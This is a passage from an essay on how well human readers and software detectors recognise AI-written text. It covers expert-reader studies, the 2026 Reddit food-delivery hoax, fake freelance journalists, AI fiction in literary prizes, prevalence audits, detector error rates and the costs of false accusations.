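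*Beyond Detection* (2026) cites Russell and colleagues' results to argue that if people can learn to recognise AI text, the skill should become a core competency for teachers and students. This goes beyond the evidence, because Russell and colleagues trained no one and chose people who already had the experience. The best result from training so far is 65% accuracy on pairs of texts, far below what the experts achieved.

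The experts were also paid to look for AI and had to justify every verdict, which made them read closely. People usually read less carefully, and their attention may fade even when they are trying. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues report that participants' judgements got worse after about 30 items. Russell and colleagues' experts judged 60 articles in each set, though they could take their time. Practised readers may well be quicker than others to suspect AI when nobody has asked them to look for it, but these experiments did not measure that.

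Even an expert's suspicion needs checking where AI text is rare. If one article in ten were AI-written, an "AI" verdict from one of the five experts would be right about 63% of the time, based on their average scores over all 300 articles. The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but that result is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 2%, which would matter to anyone checking thousands of essays.

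#### Text without the usual style

Most of the AI texts in these experiments came from fairly simple prompts, so the readers were largely recognising a chatbot's default style. Russell and colleagues tested how well a prompt could hide that style, and four of their five experts could still recognise the AI text. Text from a model that has been trained further, or fine-tuned, might be harder to detect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers fine-tuned LLMs on the complete works of individual authors. The detection software Pangram caught 97% of the AI passages produced by prompting alone, but 3% of those produced after fine-tuning.

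In the same experiment, 28 readers with graduate training in the arts chose which of two passages they preferred, one by a human writer and one by AI. They strongly preferred the human passages when the AI was only prompted, but preferred the AI passages after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning removes features that expert readers dislike in AI prose, some of which are the clues that practised readers use to detect it. It does not show that the readers could no longer tell which passages were AI, because preferring a passage is different from judging who wrote it.

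#### Clues that go out of date

Some clues disappear when companies release new models. In Russell and colleagues' experiments, the names Emily and Sarah were clues to text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. Punctuation has changed as well. The experts thought AI text used few dashes, whereas *StoryScope* (2026) treats the em dash as a mark of AI style and notes that GPT-5.4 uses it much less. A reader who kept using either rule would eventually make mistakes.

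In an article by Temple University, where the research took place, Chein says people will probably move "closer and closer to just guessing" as the models improve and the remaining clues shrink. He is now investigating whether people can learn to look for the right kind of information.

No published experiment appears to have tested practised readers on the models of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether Chein is right about them. Wang and colleagues tested much older models, such as GPT-4o. The best current evidence comes from software. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked recent LLMs to judge who had written each of thousands of documents and to explain their answers. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. It and the other leading models were only slightly less accurate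 on new stories that they could not have seen in training.

The models' explanations matched traits that earlier researchers had found in AI writing, so at least some familiar clues are still present. The companies' styles also remain distinct enough that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Someone who has learned to recognise one company's chatbot may therefore need practice with the others.

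These results make it likely that practised readers still have clues to find, but they do not show that people can see the same clues as detectors. In the chat tests, for example, a detector picked out the human far more often than the judges did.

Clues in a text's content may stay useful longer than clues in its wording. *StoryScope* compared the narrative choices, rather than the style, of human stories and stories that five LLMs wrote from the same prompts. A classifier that used only these choices performed more than 97% as well as one with additional information. Readers who learn such patterns might have less to relearn with each new model, but the classifier was trained on more than 60,000 stories, and a person would have to learn from far fewer.

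## Cases where AI text passed as genuine

The participants in these experiments knew, or soon learned, that an LLM had written some of the texts. Outside the laboratory, people encounter AI text without this warning. Journalists have reconstructed a few cases in enough detail to show who believed the text and how people discovered that AI had written it. The best documented is a Reddit post from January 2026 that received tens of thousands of votes and that an experienced technology reporter believed for a while.

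### The Reddit whistleblower

On Friday 2 January 2026, someone with a new Reddit account posted a confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food delivery company, but did not name it. The writer alleged that the company slowed standard deliveries to make paid "priority" orders look faster, gave each driver a "desperation score", and hid better-paid orders from drivers who accepted anything. Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim*, adds that the writer claimed to be using a throwaway laptop in a public library and ended with the words "I'm drunk and I'm angry".

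Tony Xu, the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash, replied on X to a screenshot of the post. He wrote that it did not describe DoorDash and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. Although he knows the business from the inside, he left open the possibility that the post was true of a competitor. Andrew Macdonald, an Uber executive responsible for Uber Eats, suspected that it was made up, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026).

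Casey Newton, a reporter who covers online platforms, also read the post that weekend. He tells the story in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. He sent the poster his contact details for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and got a message nine minutes later. They chatted for about half an hour. The poster complained that other news organisations wanted too much personal information, then offered a photo of an employee badge with the Uber Eats logo and the name hidden. The badge looked plausible to Newton. When he asked for more evidence, the poster hesitated for a few minutes, then agreed to look for some.

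On Sunday morning the poster sent Newton an 18-page report, marked "Confidential" on every page and supposedly written by an Uber research group in October 2024. Its charts and formulas made it look like the AI research papers Newton had read for work, and he admits "it initially fooled me". He lacked the technical knowledge to see that much of it was nonsense. The poster pressured him by saying other reporters had the report too, and asked when he would publish.

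Newton became more doubtful as he read on. The report supported every accusation in the post, including those that had nothing to do with scoring drivers. It ended with plans to find distressed drivers through their Apple Watches and phone microphones. The poster could not suggest any colleague who might explain it. Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can check images for SynthID, an invisible watermark Google adds to its AI images. According to Gemini, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster replied "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

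Newton published his account on Monday 5 January, three days after the post appeared. The post stayed up for at least another day. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) reports that it was online for four days, and it was gone by the time Axios covered the story on 8 January. Reddit's moderators had removed it, according to PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral. Then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*.

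Newton counted 86,000 upvotes on the AI-generated Reddit post, and Axios counted more than 87,000, along with about 5,000 comments. A screenshot on X had more than 36 million views. These numbers overstate how many people believed the story, since people may upvote a post just because it is interesting, and a view may mean only that it appeared on someone's screen. But Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before reporters exposed them.

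#### Clues in the prose and outside it

| Clue | Who raised it | Kind of clue |
|---|---|---|
| The post was in good English, but the poster's comments and messages were full of mistakes | Reddit users and Newton | Style |
| A drunk, angry person would have made more mistakes | A Slashdot commenter | Style |
| Five of eight AI tools judged the post AI-written | The Verge | Style |
| Software engineers would not rely on library wifi to hide | Nabeel Qureshi, a reader | Content |
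| The report backed up every accusation, relevant or not | Newton | Content |
| Companies do not put such plans in writing | A former ride-sharing engineer | Content |
| Priority delivery does not work as the post described | Harry Campbell, who runs a website about ride-sharing | Outside the text |
| The badge had a Google AI watermark | Newton | Outside the text |
| Uber Eats employee badges do not exist | Uber | Outside the text |
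| The poster would not give a name or suggest a colleague | Newton | Outside the text |

The style clues pointed towards AI but were not conclusive. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes the news site The Verge, which ran the 586-word post through five AI detectors and three chatbots. Two detectors classified it as human, and ChatGPT gave no clear verdict. The contrast between the polished post and the clumsy messages was better evidence because both came from the same person. Even so, a real employee might have asked a chatbot to rewrite the post. Some Slashdot commenters pointed out that a frightened whistleblower would have good reason to do this, since it hides their writing style.

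Alex Schultz, a reporter who also exchanged messages with the poster, says that AI generated the post and that the allegations were fabricated, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*. The public evidence is stronger for fabrication than for AI authorship. The fake badge and Campbell's objection, reported in Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve*, would count against the story even if a person had written the post.

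The watermark check worked because the poster had used Google's image generator. A negative result would not have shown that the badge was real, since another company's tool might have made it.

Most readers, including those who saw the screenshot on X, could not inspect a badge or question the poster. They could still have noticed that the author was anonymous and offered no proof, and the blogger behind Pixel Envy was shocked that so many people shared the post anyway. People shared it partly because delivery companies' real history made the story believable. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group that represents delivery workers in New York, told Restaurant Business that the claims fitted a pattern its members knew well.

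#### What the hoax cost

DoorDash published a five-point rebuttal of a post that had not named it. Its head of corporate affairs, Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, told Axios that the company would have responded the same way even if it had known the post was AI-generated, because millions of people were reading it. Reporters mainly lost time. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that LLMs let hoaxers supply enough evidence to keep reporters busy and away from real leads.

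Newton says the report convinced him because, for most of his career, nobody would have spent the time needed to forge one. In the odds calculation from the first section, a supporting document multiplies the odds that a source is genuine by the share of genuine sources who could supply one, divided by the share of hoaxers who would. Suppose half of genuine sources could. If only one hoaxer in a hundred would forge one, a document multiplies the odds by 50. If an LLM makes forgery so easy that half of hoaxers do it, the odds don't change.

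### Shorter cases from 2024 to 2026

Newton discovered the hoax before publishing anything. Many editors have found out only after publication, and some readers learned they had been talking to an LLM only when the people running it told them.

#### "Margaux Blanchard"

At least six publications accepted articles from a freelance journalist calling herself Margaux Blanchard. Tobitt (2025) exposed the case in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, published by the British journalism publication Press Gazette. In May 2025 Wired published a feature by Blanchard on couples who got married inside video games, and two other outlets followed it up. Wired withdrew the feature after two weeks, but two of her personal essays stayed on Business Insider's website from April until 19 August.

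According to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Wired became suspicious when the writer asked for an unusual method of payment. Jacob Furedi, editor of the new magazine Dispatch, brought the other articles to light. Blanchard had offered him a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought at once that ChatGPT had written the pitch. He then looked for the town and found no trace of it. He asked for the public records requests that Blanchard claimed to have made, but Blanchard never sent them.

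Furedi alerted Press Gazette, and Tobitt could not trace many of the people quoted in the published articles. Five outlets took articles down. The known payments were small, such as the £75 that the website Naked Politics paid. Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation that had warned about AI impersonation, concluded that its article appeared to be AI-written. Nobody has established how much of the other articles an LLM wrote.

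#### The false Caroline Williams

In June 2026 *Science* magazine published a story about how heartbeats affect the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist. The author was an impostor. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) reports that the magazine's editors and the story's sources dealt with the impostor only by email. The story stayed online for three months.

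Editors at several other magazines had also received pitches, and some asked the real Williams about them. She posted warnings on LinkedIn, and in mid-September an editor at *Science* saw them. Nobody had run the pitch and first draft through the AI detector Pangram until then. It indicated that the author had relied heavily on AI.

*Science* removed the story and is trying to recover the £1,000 fee it paid, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). The greater harm may be to other writers. The real Williams worries that editors now associate her name with bad work, and an editor at *Nature* said he had to mistrust anyone new.

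The published story was accurate, although two of its quotations came from other writers' articles. Williams, who later read the draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written", and it needed several rounds of editing to be publishable. The editors apparently blamed its faults on a weak writer. People had reworked so much of the text before publication that readers could not fairly have been expected to recognise it as AI writing.

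#### "Daniel Robson"

Canadian outlets published more than two dozen articles by Daniel Robson, who claimed to be a journalist specialising in extremism and crime. Tobitt's list describes him as an apparently AI-generated persona. Some of the articles appeared in 2025, and they stayed up until September 2026. Editors at the Turkish news site Türkiye Today had found his pitch suspicious. He refused to speak to them by video, the evidence he sent did not stand up, and his portrait looked AI-generated. His articles consistently defended the Moroccan state.

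The *Ottawa Citizen* then asked to meet him. He claimed to be abroad and to have just had emergency dental surgery, and broke off contact when the editors pressed him. At least six outlets removed his work, and the *Citizen* now insists on meeting new opinion writers in person.

Les Perreaux, the editor-in-chief of the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, had accepted an article partly because other publications had already run Robson's work. He calls this a "trust cascade", in which each publication serves as a reference for the next. The writer also responded helpfully during nearly a month of editing, which did not reveal the problem either.

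#### The Iranian opinion writers

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts from Iran whose users had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets since July 2025. The users wrote under seven invented names, mostly about international affairs. Tobitt reports that one column reached a Florida weekly, the Port St Joe *Star*, through a small think tank that often sent it material. The publisher knew the think tank and did not check the author. The same column apparently also ran in a neighbouring newspaper.

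OpenAI could find the operation because it could see what the users had typed into ChatGPT, which editors and readers could not. This is unusually strong evidence that the users relied on AI, but not that AI wrote everything. They asked ChatGPT to "review and refine" long English articles and also had it generate text. Several outlets removed the articles. The founder of Daily Kos, one of the sites involved, said the operation would worsen its existing problem with users accusing one another of being bots.

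#### The University of Zurich's commenters

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. Some of the accounts had invented identities, and Notebookcheck reports that one posed as a rape victim.

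The moderators of Reddit's r/changemyview learned of the experiment when the researchers emailed them after it had ended. The programmer Willison (2025) noted the moderators' announcement on 26 April 2025 in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The moderators needed no style clue or fact check to identify the comments as AI text, and nobody disputes that an LLM wrote them. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts, but Reddit's statement does not show that ordinary users had noticed.

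Reddit users had been debating with AI programs without having consented to it. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action, and the researchers abandoned their study.

#### Columnists writing under their own names

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* published a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, then added a note that he had used AI to condense a longer draft, which the newspaper's rules forbid. The AI detector Pangram rated the column 79% AI. The same month, readers on social media suspected that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI for a column in the *Wall Street Journal*, which Pangram rated 100% AI. "Of course I used AI," he told a reporter, though he denied that it had written the whole piece.

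Both columns got past professional editors, but at least some readers quickly recognized them as AI text by their style. Neither author had invented a name or an interviewee, so readers had little else to notice. The *Journal* defended its column as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The *Sydney Morning Herald* took the opposite view in June, when it removed an article that Cath Ellis, an academic, had drafted with Microsoft's Copilot. The newspaper cited signs such as groups of three and sentences in the form "It is not this. It is that."

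### Prizes for fiction

Judges of fiction have much weaker means of checking who wrote a story than news editors do. An editor can look up a town or call an interviewee, but a fiction writer is supposed to invent places and people.

Readers and judges have rewarded AI fiction. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a Japanese web novel that won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in a 2025 contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. The novel's author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of the text. AlphaPolis cancelled the printed edition and the manga adaptation and changed its rules. The Reader's Choice award shows that readers liked the story, though they may never have considered who wrote it.

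Yu also lists a 2023 Chinese contest whose organiser invited the writer Shen Yang to enter a story generated entirely by AI and did not tell the judges. It won second prize, but so did 17 other stories, and about 90 of the roughly 200 entries won something.

Other accusations did not hold up. In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional prize in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers claimed to recognise an LLM's style in his story, and some shared results from AI detectors. *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026) reports that the organisers examined drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines from the regional winners and concluded that AI had not been used to create the stories. They then named Nazir the overall winner. By then *Granta*, the literary magazine that had published the winning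 stories, had ended its partnership with the prize.

In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza faced a similar accusation after winning the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified his whole story as AI-generated, apart from lines quoted from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI, as Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*. He argued that a writer's style can change a great deal in five years and that detection technology is biased against African writers. He was cleared after a month-long inquiry, according to a November report in Lithuanian by 15min, *Dirbtiniu intelektu pasinaudojęs įtartas literatūros premijos laureatas išteisintas* (2026).

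Thélyson Orélien's novel won a prize from the French retailer Fnac in 2026, then lost its place on the longlist for the Goncourt, France's leading literary award, over allegations of AI use. His publisher dropped him in October after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working files. Orélien had denied that a machine wrote any of the novel's sentences, and the publisher said it still did not know how much AI he had used.

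The drafts and working files gave the organisers and publisher evidence that was unavailable to readers of the finished book. A detector's result alone is weaker evidence. In 2024 the organisers of a Singapore poetry competition withdrew their list of eight winners after concluding, partly from the results of two detectors, that three had submitted AI poems. One of the detectors was QuillBot, which later classified the Reddit whistleblower's post as human-written.

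### How people found out

| Case | What first raised doubt | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit whistleblower | An implausible story and an evasive source | Badge watermark, Uber's statement |
| Margaux Blanchard | Odd payment request, pitch that sounded like ChatGPT | Town that did not exist, people nobody could trace |
| False Caroline Williams | Suspicious emails to other editors | The real Williams |
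| Daniel Robson | Suspicious pitch | Refusal to meet, evidence that fell apart |
| Iranian opinion writers | OpenAI's investigation | ChatGPT account records |
| Zurich commenters | The researchers' email | The researchers' email |
| Hausmann and Druckenmiller | Style, at least for Druckenmiller | Their own admissions or the newspaper's note |

Style helped raise suspicion in some of these cases, but confirmation always came from identities, facts, records or admissions. Practical details also mattered. Besides Wired's payment problem, Tobitt lists the *Mississippi Free Press*, whose editors did not suspect a columnist until an invoice arrived in a different name.

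Talking to the writer is another simple check. Tom Zeller Jr., the editor of the science magazine *Undark*, describes in Columbia Journalism Review an elaborate pitch about American recruitment policy in the Vietnam War. He and his colleagues could tell that AI had written it, and they insisted on speaking to the writer. They reached a young person, possibly a child, who did not know the material in her pitch but had placed articles elsewhere.

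People sometimes publish AI text without deleting the chatbot's remarks to them, so any reader can spot it. In July 2026 the local news site Bristol Live posted a story on Facebook that ended with an offer to "generate some alternative headlines", and readers pointed it out in the comments. Such cases don't show how many similar posts had those remarks deleted before publication.

These cases cannot show how well style works as a clue, because they leave out the texts that readers caught by their style straight away. Furedi receives many pitches that he thinks ChatGPT wrote, and he does not answer them. The style of the published texts had already got past at least one editor, so something other than style was more likely to expose them.

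The columns by Hausmann and Druckenmiller also show that the pattern depends on the kind of deception. Investigators can check a false identity, but when a real author quietly uses a chatbot, the prose may be the only clue. Such authors are probably much more common than impostors, and their AI text may be the hardest to confirm unless they admit to it.

### Why known cases give no rate or typical delay

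Exposed cases cannot show how often AI text passes as genuine, because they leave out the texts that nobody has caught. The false Caroline Williams also pitched to *Undark*, and Zeller turned the story down only because the idea did not suit the magazine. If it had suited the magazine and the real Williams had not posted her warnings, *Undark* might have published the impostor and never known.

The delays are just as misleading. The Reddit post lasted three days before Newton exposed it, the *Science* story three months and some of the Iranian articles perhaps more than a year. As the first section explained, the average delay among known cases is almost certainly shorter than the true average. A simple calculation shows how much shorter it can be. Suppose that outlets publish many AI articles in the same month, each with the same chance of exposure in every later month, and that someone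 counts the exposed ones after a year.

| Chance of exposure each month | Exposed within a year | Average delay among exposed articles | True average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 5.9 months | 20 months |
| 1% | 11% | 6.4 months | 100 months |

In the second row, nearly nine in ten articles are still undetected after a year, and the true average delay is more than eight years. Yet the exposed articles have an average delay of about six months in both rows, because the delay among known cases mostly reflects how long people have been looking.

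Exposed cases are also skewed towards people who pitch repeatedly, because more editors have a chance to notice the deception. If each editor has a 10% chance of seeing through a pitch, someone who pitches to twenty editors has an 88% chance of being found out. Blanchard, Robson and the false Williams all approached several outlets, and the first two came to light through a new pitch to another editor.

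The lists also depend on who looks for cases. Journalists write about deceived journalists more readily than about deceived readers of hotel reviews. OpenAI can investigate ChatGPT accounts, but it cannot see text generated with a model on someone's own computer. As more people run prominent articles through Pangram, the lists will probably include more real authors who used AI and a smaller share of impostors, even if neither group changes its behaviour.

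False accusations can also inflate a list of cases. Anyone who had counted accusations against prize-winning writers in October 2026 would have included Nazir and Kundizeza, whom later findings cleared. To estimate how common undisclosed AI text is, researchers have to check everything an outlet publishes, or a random sample, and allow for their detector's errors.

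## Reader suspicion outside the laboratory

Some readers write about their suspicions without being asked. Amazon customers complain that a book reads like ChatGPT, and Wikipedia editors flag passages they think an LLM wrote. To work out how much AI text these readers miss, researchers also need to know how much of it the readers encounter, and estimates of that amount depend on AI detectors.

### Accusations in Amazon reviews

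For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 1,577 reviews of 78 bestselling books from eight Amazon categories in early 2026. Three of the categories were about AI, and the others ranged from computer security to gardening. Dibia searched for accusations in the 863 reviews that gave a book one to three stars. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted a rating of 5 or more as an accusation. A second LLM rated a sample of the reviews and gave the same rating 99% of the time.

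This method flagged 38 critical reviews (4.4%) as accusing a book of being AI-written. Two of them did not mention AI authorship, including one from 2018 whose writer suspected a human ghostwriter. In the Generative AI category, the method flagged 13 of 37 critical reviews, all about the same three books. In the other seven categories combined, the rate was 3%.

Dibia took the critical reviews that Amazon ranks as most helpful and collected extra one-star reviews, so suspicion of AI is probably less common among all reviews than in this sample. But some readers must have suspected AI without writing a review. The study therefore can't show what share of readers became suspicious.

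| Main evidence in the review | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style, such as em dashes | 8 |
| None, only the accusation | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Bad grammar or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who does not seem to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other books | 1 |

Few reviewers gave conclusive evidence of AI writing. Seven of the 36 pointed to visible AI output or a missing author, which another customer could check. Four treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the expert readers in the previous sections expected AI text to contain hardly any mistakes.

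#### How many accusations were right

Dibia did not try to establish which books contained AI text, but at least two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. By my count from the paper's figures, 223 of the critical reviews were of books published before 2023, and 0.9% of those reviews accused the book of containing AI text, compared with 5.3% for newer books.

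If reviewers wrongly accused newer books at the same rate as older ones, about one in six accusations against the newer books would be mistaken. That estimate rests on only two reviews and is probably too low, because some people reviewed the older books before ChatGPT came out.

Other patterns suggest that many accusations had some basis. Eight of the 15 self-published books drew at least one accusation, compared with 11 of the 52 from established publishers, and self-published authors are probably more likely to rely on AI. In eight cases, several reviewers independently accused the same book, and in four of these at least one reviewer cited concrete evidence such as a missing author.

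A book's subject also affects whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was on a non-technical subject such as gardening. Books about AI may contain more AI text, but the topic may also prompt readers to suspect AI. The second explanation would fit truth-default theory, in which something has to trigger suspicion.

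Accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its most helpful critical reviews said AI had written it. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so any book that suspicion had pushed off the lists would be missing from the data.

### How much AI text is in circulation

Accusations are rare compared with the estimated amount of AI text that people publish. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's AI detector to check 10,000 English-language webpages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

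The 35% figure is less certain for the whole web because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, reports that the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Almost all of those flags must be wrong, so the true share in the July 2026 snapshot may be closer to 9% than 10%.

Other estimates are as high or higher. Search Engine Journal reports that researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive found AI text on 35% of new websites by mid-2025. It also reports that Graphite, a search marketing firm, judged 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026 to be mainly AI-generated. The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. None of these figures measures how often a typical reader meets AI text, since a page that nobody visits counts as much as a popular one.

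Such studies cannot cover private messages, but people can report their own habits. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% a year later. The share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%.

#### American newspapers

Newspaper readers have more reason to expect a human author. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram's detector to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

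The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 28% for weather reports, which newspapers have long automated, and 31% for articles in languages other than English. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, like the columnists in the previous section.

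Newspapers rarely told readers about their use of AI. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and 193 of them (96.5%) did not disclose any use of AI. The paper also says that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use, but this figure describes their policies. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy allowing AI, 2 banned it and 186 had no public policy.

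Even a reporter may not know that their own article contains AI text. One article that the detector classified as human-written included a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had sent the reporter a chatbot's answer.

The false alarm rate appears low enough to trust the overall figure. Pangram, the detector, flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, only about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. But national opinion pieces differ from local weather and sports reports, where the rate could be higher. Some of the researchers work for Pangram. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human verdicts in a test sample but only 78.4% of its AI verdicts. The researchers attribute much of that disagreement to how the two programs treat mixed texts.

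The audit shows that readers would usually have had to notice the AI text without help, but it did not measure how many did.

### How reliable the detectors are

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas tested detectors independently. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. Four LLMs, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching set. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates across the six types of text and, for missed AI passages, also across the four LLMs.

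| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 to 0.8% | 0 to 2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0 to 2.2% | 0 to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0 to 2.4% | 0 to 7% |
| RoBERTa | 31 to 78% | 0.5 to 51% |

RoBERTa, a free detector trained on GPT-2's output, was useless on newer text. Anyone who judges detectors by programs of that generation will underestimate the best current ones.

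The three commercial detectors all did worst on short reviews. Jabarian and Imas judged two of them unsuitable for passages under 50 words, but the third, Pangram, largely maintained its performance. Pangram also detected AI text rewritten with StealthGPT, a program for evading detectors.

These error rates make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and type of text that gave the best results on these same passages. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher or editor could not tune a detector this way without already knowing who wrote the texts. But Pangram also did well when the researchers set the threshold without tuning it.

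Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran detectors available in June 2026 on text from newer LLMs. It used 495 passages of about 500 words that well-known writers had published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages on similar topics, either from a prompt of a few words or by imitating an author's style after seeing five of that author's passages.

| Kind of error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
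|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, short prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Detectors work well on text from people who type a short request and publish the result. They miss more when someone gives the LLM examples to imitate, especially in scientific writing, where each detector missed at least about a quarter of the imitations. Audits like the newspaper one probably undercount AI text produced this way.

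An error rate that hardly affects an audit can still be serious for an individual writer. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages by published fiction writers, almost one in ten. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 60.

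### Human writing taken for AI

Readers who accuse someone of using AI often disagree about what AI writing looks like. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) compares accusations in different communities. Students described AI writing as neutral and "soulless", while Wikipedia editors flagged text for being promotional or too enthusiastic. Both groups may have been right about the texts they saw, since an LLM's style depends on the task. Each group also seems to have noticed departures from the writing it expected, such as enthusiasm in an encyclopaedia, which is supposed to be neutral.

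The paper argues that people also use accusations of AI writing to police how others write. A Wikipedia editor who says a paragraph sounds like AI may mean it does not belong in an encyclopaedia, whoever wrote it. Some Amazon customers seem to use "AI-generated" similarly, as a general complaint about formulaic prose.

#### What accusations cost

Writers can lose contracts over suspected AI use before anyone has published evidence. In 2026 Jerry Falade, a graduate student at Southern Methodist University, lost a $2 million book deal after his agents withdrew his novel. Falade denies using AI except for research. He says that nobody asked him about it, that he did not agree to have the book run through AI detectors, and that the scrutiny was partly due to his race. To Vima reports that he told an interviewer he had barely been able to sleep or eat.

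Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) treats it as telling that the author's own agents withdrew the book, since they are supposed to protect his interests. The withdrawal is weak evidence of AI use, because agents may also want to protect their reputation with publishers. The agents have not said how they reached their conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was right.

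In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers online accused her of using AI. Ballard denies using it herself but says an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier, self-published version did. If so, the readers may have correctly detected AI text but wrongly assumed that she had generated it. She said her mental health was "at an all time low", according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026).

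Neither case is a proven false accusation. Jamir Nazir and Simbarashe Kundizeza, the prize-winning writers from the previous section, have stronger claims to have been wrongly accused, because inquiries cleared them. Readers have better evidence when they find an error that anyone can check. For example, Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) describes how readers found in May 2026 that a chatbot had invented some of the citations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*.

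#### Students

In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Some may have used AI and denied it, but that alone would not explain the difference between groups unless some groups were more likely to lie about it.

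Students also describe accusations on Reddit, where *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 posts by students who said they were falsely accused and 33 by students who admitted they had been caught cheating with AI. A student who feels wronged has more reason to post, so these counts don't mean that false accusations are three times as common as true ones.

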